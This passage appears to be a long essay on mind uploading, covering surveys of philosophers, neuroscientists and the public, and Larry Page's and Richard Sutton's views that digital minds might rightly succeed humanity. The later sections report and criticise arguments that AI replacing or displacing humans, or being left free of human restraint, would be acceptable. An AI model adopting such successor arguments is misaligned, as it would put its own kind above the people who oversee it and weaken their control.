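Uploads could also keep backups, which Sandberg and Bostrom list among the personal benefits. Hanson calculates that ems could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. If the patient kept copies at three sites, and each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in a million. But a war or a bankruptcy could destroy several at once. Keeping more copies also raises the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 1% yearly chance of theft, the chance of losing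 control of at least one copy in a year would be about 3%. The patient would have to decide how much risk of theft to accept for more protection against death.

Uploading might also offer experiences that no human body allows. Hauskeller quotes two enthusiasts who imagine a virtual life, free of physical pain, that would make our present form seem "a dim state of antiquated existence". Kurzweil stresses speed, since signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres a second and electronic ones at up to 300 million. Agar wonders whether thoughts that fast would last long enough to be conscious. An upload could run more slowly to avoid this risk, but it would then lose much of its speed advantage.

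### Uploading itself or the people who run it

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that the vulnerability of emulated people is more a problem of institutional design than of individual ethics. One way to apply this is to ask which objections to uploading would remain if companies were honest, laws were good and computers were well protected.

| Objection | Under good institutions |
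|---|---|
| She loses her living body | Remains, though a better artificial body would help |
| A greater intellect changes what she cares about | Remains only if she accepts the upgrades |
| The company edits, sells or deletes her | Mostly disappears |
| Copies compete until they earn only their running costs | Disappears only if governments limit copying |
| A thief mistreats a stolen copy | Becomes less likely but stays possible |

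Only the loss of the living body is clearly an objection to uploading itself, and people will weigh it differently. Copying is harder to classify, because institutions determine how often scans are misused, but only a person who exists as data can be stolen and run in secret. Hanson thinks limiting copies would require strong global coordination and a level of surveillance that is hard to manage.

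Unlike a healthy person, who can wait to see what laws and companies emerge, the patient would have to agree now to live under institutions that may not exist for decades. She could leave instructions that the company run only one copy, never edit it and erase it on request, but these would protect her only if somebody was still willing to enforce them. Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to suicide, which would limit how long a bad life could last, though a stolen copy could hardly enforce that right.

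## What philosophers, scientists and the public believe

Several surveys address mind uploading, but each covers only part of the question. Researchers have surveyed philosophers on whether a person survives uploading, neuroscientists on whether a preserved brain holds enough information to build an emulation, and specialists in digital minds on whether an emulation could have experiences. Psychologists have asked members of the public whether uploading is wrong.

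### Philosophers on survival

Chalmers and the philosopher David Bourget ran the largest of these surveys in October and November 2020. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited, or 23%, completed the survey. They invited the regular staff of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries, and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Everyone answered 40 main questions and ten chosen at random from another 60, and could go on to answer the rest. The uploading question was one of the 60, and about 1,000 people answered it.

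PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the question's wording: "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The table shows the share of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some rows add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind uploading | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5%, other 18.4% |
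| Teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter | Death 40.1%, survival 35.2%, other 24.8% |
| Personal identity | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9%, other 26.6% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5%, other 22.7% |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 22.5% |
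| Chinese room | Doesn't understand 67.1%, understands 17.8%, other 14.9% |
| Are some future AI systems conscious? | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |

Philosophers who think uploading is death outnumber those who think it is survival by about two to one. But "death" could mean that the emulation feels nothing or that it is somebody else. It is also unclear from the wording whether the replacement is gradual, which matters a great deal to people like Goldwater and Weber.

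The teletransporter question helps separate the two reasons. The rebuilt traveller has an ordinary living brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that he is conscious. A philosopher who answers "death" must therefore doubt that the traveller is the same person. Since 40% gave that answer, doubts about identity could account for most of the 54% who think uploading is death. The gap of 14 percentage points roughly measures how many more philosophers object when the new brain is digital. The share who doubt that a digital brain could be conscious may be larger, because some who think the teletransporter kills may also have that doubt.

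### Believing in digital minds but not in survival

More philosophers accept that some future AI systems will be conscious than accept that people would survive uploading. At least about 12% expect conscious AI without thinking that people would survive uploading. The real figure is probably higher, because Bourget and Chalmers found a correlation of only 0.36 between the two answers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

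The correlation between believing that people would survive uploading and believing that they would survive the teletransporter is much stronger, at 0.65. Squaring the correlations shows that philosophers' views on the teletransporter account for about 42% of the variation in their views on uploading, compared with about 13% for their views on conscious AI.

Philosophers' theories of personal identity predict their views on uploading less well than one might expect. The correlation is also 0.36, and at least 16% of philosophers seem to hold a psychological view of identity without accepting that uploading is survival. Some of them may think the psychology must continue in the same brain, and others may doubt that a program has any psychology to continue.

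The question about AI also differs slightly from the patient's question. A philosopher might expect a neuron-by-neuron emulation, but not a chatbot, to be conscious, or might think conscious AI is possible but doubt that anyone will build it.

Including volunteers for extra questions seems to have made little difference to the uploading result, though they might be unusually keen on uploading. Counting those who skipped the question or didn't know the topic, 25.0% of respondents chose survival. Among those who got the question at random, the figure was 24.7%, or 25.1% after a correction for gender and specialism. Keenness did affect answers about choosing immortality. Overall, 43% said yes and 40% said no, but in the random group 37% said yes and 44% said no. Philosophers are also wary of a purely virtual life. Only 13% would enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies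 whatever experiences one likes.

PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles* lists publications from only those two survey waves, and the uploading question was new in 2020, so no trend can be reported. Opinion on the teletransporter barely changed in comparable departments, where 36% chose survival both times. Opinion on AI may have changed more, because the philosophers answered the 2020 survey two years before ChatGPT's release. In that survey, 3.4% thought some AI system of the time was conscious.

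### Specialists on digital minds

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds*. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only those with at least a roughly human capacity for welfare. The median estimate of the probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. The median estimate that anyone would ever create one was 73%. For creation by specific dates, the medians were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

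The participants also judged different kinds of computer system. The figures are medians.

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning system, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as a neuromorphic computer | 85% | 10% |
| None, because nobody ever creates a digital mind | – | 20% |

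The 15% for brain simulations is mostly a forecast about which technology will arrive first, so it is less discouraging for the patient than it may look. The 88% is more relevant to her question, but it covers only whether some brain simulation could have experiences. Caviola and Saad didn't ask whether an upload would be the person it was copied from, so a participant could answer 100% and still expect her to die.

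The researchers recruited participants partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and acknowledge that this probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimate of the probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among specialists in digital minds and in AI, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters. On average, the AI specialists expected their own group's median to be 32%, when it was 50%.

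*Futures with Digital Minds* cites a larger and more representative survey that gives some support to the small group of specialists' overall date. In that survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, AI researchers and members of the American public both gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience, the same year as the specialists.

### Neuroscientists on preserved brains

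In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked neuroscientists whether preserving a brain's structure would preserve its memories. Between August and October 2024, 312 responded: 33 from a group of researchers who had mostly published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were 12.1% and 7.3%, respectively, and about a quarter of those who started the survey didn't finish it.

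Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, rather than of molecular details. Fewer (45.6%) agreed that scientists could in theory extract at least one specific memory, such as a password, from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1% disagreed.

The researchers then described an animal's brain preserved with chemicals and cold under ideal conditions, and asked for the probability that somebody could in theory use it to build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40% if scientists had recorded brain activity only from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. The patient's case is much closer to the first scenario, because surgeons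 can record from only a tiny fraction of her neurons before she dies.

Perhaps few respondents think the odds are near 40%. On the closely related question of whether a preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists were more doubtful, with a median of 30% compared with 50% for the conference group, though a difference of that size could be chance in so small a sample.

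The median respondent expected the first emulation of the worm *C. elegans* around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. They gave human emulation a 10% chance by 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. These estimates fit the view that brain simulations are unlikely to be the first digital minds. They also mean that a brain preserved for uploading might have to stay in storage for a century.

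Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined an emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour would be indistinguishable from the original's, so a neuroscientist who gave 90% could still believe that the emulation would feel nothing. Two of the researchers have an evident interest in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book on why we should abolish death. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it is unlikely to have attracted preservation enthusiasts in particular.

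In October 2025 the team surveyed 334 American doctors, recruited through an online platform for healthcare workers. They included 150 primary care doctors and 184 specialists in fields such as neurology and palliative care. Zeleznikow-Johnston describes the survey in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, and the results appeared in a journal in 2026. Revival need not mean uploading, since a future doctor might repair the brain instead. According to the medical site epocrates, the researchers argue that doctors' openness to preservation is a reason to develop clearer clinical and legal rules for patients who request it. Zeleznikow-Johnston said that doctors who have thought about preservation tend to be more receptive to it. That may be because the evidence persuades them, or because doctors who are already receptive are more likely to think about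 it.

### The public on whether uploading is wrong

The main studies of public attitudes are about morality. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 952 participants. In the pilot, 268 Americans read a story based on Moravec's surgery and judged the actions of its main character, a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that do the robot surgeon's work. His body falls limp to the floor and he wakes up inside the computer.

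In one study, people who cared more about moral purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned uploading more. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. Older people disapproved more, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*. The researchers also varied whether a hypothetical scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee, and whether his body died, and concluded that these details didn't explain their results.

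People who were anxious about death approved of the upload more, as one might expect. More surprisingly, so did people who condemn suicide, even though some philosophers compare destructive uploading to suicide. This is probably because the scientist wakes up in the story, which establishes that the upload is conscious and strongly implies that it is him. Their approval is therefore not evidence that they would otherwise have believed either.

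In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues gave a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers from an online research panel. Participants rated nine statements, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct way", from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings so that higher scores meant more approval.

| Belief about an afterlife | Participants | Average approval |
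|---|---|---|
| There is none | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| There is one | 340 | 3.91 |

Approval across the whole sample works out to about 4.2, just above the middle of the scale. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also tended to approve less, but only weakly (correlation −0.19). About two thirds of the people recruited called themselves atheist or agnostic, so a more religious population might well approve less. An earlier study found that religiosity reduced approval among Americans but not among Finns.

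### Comparing the answers

People who have already made plans like the patient's are more optimistic than philosophers. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, a survey of people interested in freezing themselves for later revival, 43% said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. The respondents were self-selected. They were also reporting what they cared about, so someone who agrees with Parfit could give that answer and still deny that the upload would strictly be them.

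Multiplying these results would not give the patient valid odds of survival. The neuroscientists' 40% is a typical probability estimate, while the philosophers' 27.5% is the share who answered "survival". If those philosophers were certain of their answer and all the others thought it a close call, the average probability of survival would be well above 27.5%. The philosophers were also judging the whole outcome, so multiplying their figure by the specialists' 88% would count doubts about consciousness twice.

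The surveys show which steps informed people disagree about. Most of the specialists think a brain simulation could be conscious, though they may have joined the field because they already thought so. Neuroscientists mostly agree on roughly where memories are stored, but disagree about whether they could be recovered from a preserved brain alone. Philosophers who agree that a machine could be conscious disagree about whether a person could become such a machine.

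Surveys can't establish which side is right. Bourget and Chalmers don't present their survey results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophers tend to converge on it. Giving more weight to specialists might not help either. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The survey can't show whether studying the arguments convinced the specialists or whether believers were more likely to choose the subject.

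## Larry Page's case for digital minds as the way to the stars

Someone who thinks a machine could be conscious, but that no human could become one, may still want digital minds to fill the galaxy. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is probably the most influential person to have argued for this. He has apparently never explained the view at length in public, so it has to be pieced together from other people's accounts. Most of them describe one late-night argument with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX.

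### The quarrel in Napa Valley

Tegmark gives the fullest account in *Life 3.0* (2017). On 18 July 2015 he and Page attended a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley, California. Over dinner they discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, and Page argued that the question was a red herring. After cocktails Page and Musk debated the future of AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

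In Tegmark's paraphrase, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. He thought that if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome was almost certain to be good. He also thought that life should spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it "would need to do so in digital form". He worried mainly that fear of AI would delay this future, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist" for treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

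Tegmark was there and published his account two years later. He plainly likes Page but disagrees with him, having co-founded an institute that promotes AI safety. He reports Page's conclusions but gives few of Page's reasons for them.

Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two of the party's guests for *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times account. In that account, Page predicted that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, with the best one winning. Tegmark mentions neither prediction. The argument lasted for hours, so it could have included all of this, but people would be part of the future if they merged with machines, whereas they might lose a competition for resources.

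Musk's own versions make Page sound worse than anything in Tegmark's account does. In April 2026 Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he helped found. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), he told the court that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

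Musk had a stake in the story. He told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult, and he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. But Musk didn't invent the quarrel for the trial, since he had already described it in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (Al-Sibai, *Elon Musk Claims Google Co-Founder Is Building a “Digital God”*).

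The accounts also disagree about the date. *The control key* (2023) puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. A Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, puts it in 2017, although the essay relies on Tegmark's book. Tegmark's exact date is the most credible, since the New York Times and Musk's testimony both give the same year. People may have merged several arguments into one. In *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of a 1 December podcast interview published by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), Musk says he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and talked with him about AI dozens or hundreds of times.

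### The argument in steps

Tegmark's report suggests roughly this argument:

1. Life ought to spread through the galaxy.
2. Only digital life can do so.
3. If people leave digital minds free, the outcome will almost certainly be good.
4. So people should build digital minds and not hold them back.

None of these steps involves uploading. AI systems built from scratch would do just as well as copies of people. They will probably also be ready much sooner, since the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 typically expected the first human emulation around 2125.

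The patient's doubts about personal identity therefore do not affect Page's case. If a destructive scan killed her and a new conscious person woke up with her memories, that person could still have a good life near another star. Only the version of his plan in which people merge with machines needs a theory of who survives. But if conscious experience requires living tissue, or circuits unlike those of ordinary computers, the patient's plan fails and Page's may too.

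Anyone who wants the galaxy to contain conscious experience has a reason to prefer uploads to other AI, because an accurate emulation copies the organisation of a brain that was certainly conscious.

### Ships, probes and radio

The case for step 2 comes mostly from physics. The energy of motion of an object with mass m and speed v is

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light, γ − 1 is about 0.005, so each kilogram needs about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. A one-gigawatt power station produces that much in about five days. A ship that carries people also has to carry air, food, shielding and machinery, and 1,000 tonnes would be modest for a voyage of decades. It would need a million times as much energy as a one-kilogram probe, which is roughly three quarters of what all of humanity uses in a year.

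| | Crewed ship, 1,000 tonnes | Probe, 1 kg | Stored mind sent by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of motion | 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules | None, though the transmitter needs power |
| Time to the nearest star | 42 years | 42 years | 4.2 years, plus the time it takes to send |
| Needed on arrival | Somewhere people can live | Materials and energy | A receiver and a computer |

The travellers also have to stop. For a rocket, the mass at departure divided by the mass that arrives is

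e^(Δv/u)

where Δv is the total change in speed and u is the speed of the exhaust. Suppose the exhaust leaves at 3% of the speed of light, which would take an engine far beyond anything in use. Reaching a tenth of the speed of light then takes 28 kilograms at departure for each kilogram delivered. Speeding up and slowing down again takes about 790. The probe would set out weighing less than a tonne, and the crewed ship nearly 800,000 tonnes.

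An astronaut who left at 30 would arrive at 72, and most stars are much further away. A digital crew could stay switched off for the journey. Centauri Dreams (2025), a site about interstellar flight, similarly predicts a fully autonomous craft carrying machine intellects as humanity's "descendants", though it notes that people will find it hard to identify with them.

One kilogram is an optimistic figure for the probe, however. To host minds at its destination, it would have to carry a powerful computer or build one using rock and sunlight, and nobody knows how to fit a factory that could do this into a kilogram. A ten-tonne probe would still need only a hundredth of the crewed ship's energy.

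Once a receiver exists, later travellers can go by radio at the speed of light. Tegmark estimates that a person's synapses store about 100 terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁴ bits. Sending that much would take 25 years at a million bits a second, or nine days at a billion. An emulation that included the brain's chemistry would be larger. A person who travelled this way would be in the position of Parfit's traveller to Mars, with a copy waking up at the far end. This wouldn't be a concern for an AI system that didn't mind being copied.

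All this makes a strong case that digital travel is easier, but not that it is the only way for life to spread. A ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about a hundredth of the energy per kilogram. It would take over 400 years to reach the nearest star, so the passengers' descendants would be the ones to arrive. Crossing the whole galaxy at that speed would take about ten million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of more than ten billion.

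Biological life could also use small probes. Tegmark puts the information in human DNA at about a gigabyte, a hundred-thousandth of what he thinks the synapses hold. A probe could carry that information or receive it by radio, and machines at the destination could in principle use it to build cells and raise children. This is far beyond present technology, and raising children without parents might be cruel. But anyone who expects a small probe to build a civilisation of digital minds can't easily call it impossible. Page's claim about the galaxy is much more plausible if he meant that digital life would get there first.

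### Whether consciousness is a red herring

Tegmark doesn't explain why Page thought the question of machine consciousness was a red herring. Page may have meant that the future will go the same way whether or not the machines are conscious. That is a reasonable forecast, since an unconscious probe would reach its star as quickly as a conscious one. But Page also thought life *should* spread, and no one can judge from a forecast whether that would be good.

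"Life" does not have to mean conscious life. Tegmark deliberately defines it broadly, as a process that maintains its complexity and replicates, in *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from his book published in Scientific American. Unconscious factories that built more factories would meet this definition. If Page meant something similar, digital life could fill the galaxy without ever enjoying anything.

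Bostrom, who co-wrote the brain emulation roadmap, described a future like this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Tegmark seems to agree about what would be missing. He writes in *Life 3.0*, as quoted in sive.rs's reading notes, that there was no beauty before the universe "awoke", because beauty exists only for those who perceive it.

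The blogger Scott Alexander directed the worry at Page in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He describes one far future in which robots and cyborgs colonise the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that humans couldn't understand and remember their human ancestors fondly. In another, an unconscious AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept the first future but not the second, and he thinks erasing consciousness from the universe would be a loss, "maybe a total loss".

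People who value knowledge or complexity for its own sake might find something worthwhile in a galaxy of unconscious scientists, but few would think it worth giving up humanity for.

Page may have had a better reason for his remark, the belief that any machine clever enough to outcompete people would be conscious. Alexander calls this the lucky case, in which consciousness is a basic feature of information processing. In the unlucky case, only a tiny subset of the useful ways to process information produces it. Nobody knows which is true, and even the digital minds specialists, who are probably more sympathetic than most, typically gave only a 70% chance that a machine learning system could have experiences in principle.

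Page may also have been objecting to the word "necessarily". If machines can be conscious but needn't be, people could simply send the conscious kind. This would answer the worry, but it fits badly with his wish to leave digital minds free and, in the New York Times version, with the prediction that the best will win. Competition favors minds that gather resources and copy themselves quickly. If consciousness uses any extra energy, unconscious machines have an advantage. Somebody would have to restrain the competition to guarantee that the machines that spread through the galaxy are conscious.

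Page's fear of delay is also weak on his own terms. If a galaxy full of good digital lives would last a billion years, a century's delay would lose one ten-millionth of that time. Waiting would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of an unconscious galaxy by more than about one in ten million. Bostrom made a similar argument in 2003 about safety and the speed of technological progress. The calculation leaves out people alive now, who might want to see the digital future or benefit from its medicine. It also assumes that a century of research would reduce that risk, though no known experiment could settle whether a perfectly behaved machine feels anything. Even so, the reduction needed to justify waiting is very small.

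### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, by analogy with racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his writing about animals. Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, so a pig's pain matters as much as a similar pain in a person. In his view, a stone has no interests because it cannot suffer.

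Page's accusation that Musk is a speciesist presupposes that digital beings have interests. If they feel nothing, Musk doesn't wrong them by preferring people. Page can't consistently make the accusation and also treat consciousness as irrelevant, unless he thinks a being can have interests without being conscious. That view is possible, since an AI system that pursues goals might have an interest in achieving them even if it never feels satisfied or disappointed. But Page would need to defend it, and no account of the party suggests that he did.

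The accusation of speciesism also doesn't apply to people who doubt digital consciousness for reasons unrelated to species. A biological naturalist who thinks that feeling requires metabolism would also deny that a robot built by dolphins could feel. She may be mistaken about metabolism, but she isn't favouring her own species. The accusation does apply to someone who agrees that a patient's upload suffers as the patient once did, but gives its pain no weight because it runs on silicon.

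Even if the digital beings are conscious, giving their interests equal weight doesn't mean letting them replace us. Alexander imagines scientists detecting a fleet of conscious, more advanced aliens on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources, and asks whether people should use a clever trick to stop it. He bets that even Page would side with humanity. He compares the choice to that of Native Americans, whom nobody sensible would call racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property settle the matter, and those rights would also protect conscious machines from us.

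This is a good answer to the view that Musk attributed to Page in court. It applies less well to a peaceful handover, in which people have fewer children each generation and leave the galaxy to machines that never harmed them. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept being replaced if the AI didn't do it by force.

In Huxiu's translation, Musk recalls telling Page at the party that humans had to go on existing and that the future shouldn't contain only machine consciousness. That request is more modest than the insult implies, because someone could make it while giving every digital mind full consideration.

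### Descendants, mergers and successors

Tegmark calls Page's position digital utopianism and names Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Richard Sutton as fellow believers. They differ in what they expect to happen to people. Moravec's title *Mind Children* presents intelligent machines as our offspring, but his robot surgeon would also let people join them. Kurzweil's character Jack becomes digital one part at a time. In both scenarios, it matters whether uploading preserves the person.

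Page's merger, as the New York Times describes it, would also include people. Alexander doubts this will happen. He points out that surgeons could implant guns and swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Connecting a calculator to the brain would be little better than holding one, and a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that the result might no longer be the same person. A merger also might not keep its advantage for long in a contest that the best intelligence wins. Chess offers a narrow example. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, a grandmaster and a chess program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

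The argument made by Sutton, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025, doesn't depend on anyone surviving. In the Wall Street Journal essay that Slashdot excerpts, he compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Asked whether he could accept AIs wiping out humanity, he said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He said "I think it would be OK" if humans were keeping the universe from being the best it could be.

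The comparison with children leaves out why parents trust their children. Children have the same kind of brain as their parents, so parents know that their children feel things. Children also rarely kill their parents, and parents restrain them for years. The people Sutton is answering can object to the killing without believing that DNA is sacred. His last remark is harder to dispute because it is conditional, but it leaves open what makes one universe better than another. He also says that humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now, but nothing can be interesting unless someone is there to find it interesting.

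It is unclear how many people in AI agree with Sutton, and nobody seems to have surveyed them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the essay's writer that few people hold such views but that those who do have great influence. His evidence is anecdotal and comes from hearing these views at dinners and parties.

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks these ideas are dangerous. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) uses "digital eugenics" to mean the wish to do away with biology, either by uploading ourselves or by building separate AI systems to replace us. Torres argues that earlier eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate the others, while the new ones want a new species to take over. Torres cites a June 2025 symposium in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind".

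Torres also thinks that uploading would save nobody, because a self can't be copied the way a program can. If that is right, a society that uploaded everyone and destroyed their bodies would have gone extinct, even though its digital citizens remembered being human.

The word "eugenics" is a poor fit for a dying patient who chooses to be scanned, because governments forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics and the patient imposes nothing on anyone. The comparison is fairer for a company that sets out to build humanity's replacement without asking everyone else. Page's wish to leave digital minds free is open to the same complaint, because everyone on Earth would bear the risk of his being wrong about the outcome.

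### Musk and the bootloader

A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that on 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. By October 2026 he could describe the same role as a success. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports him saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still had concerns about safety.

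That is close to what Page was defending in 2015. Later in October, Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview that people could not expect to stay in control of machines a million times more intelligent than themselves. He expected such machines to treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, by watching them from a distance. Huxiu also translated this interview, again as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026).

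The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from another interview, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Mowshowitz is a critic of Musk's approach to AI safety, and his reading conflicts with what Musk told the court in April. If he is right, Musk and Page now mostly agree about AIs succeeding humans, but still disagree about whether consciousness matters.

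In the December interview Musk again took humanity's side. He expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he doesn't think it should replace people. His ideal is the world of Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines look after humans and help them flourish. He also argued that humans should remain as a backstop, because they have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, while nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is. The same reasoning applies to experience, since a galaxy with people in it would still contain conscious beings if the machines turn out to feel nothing.
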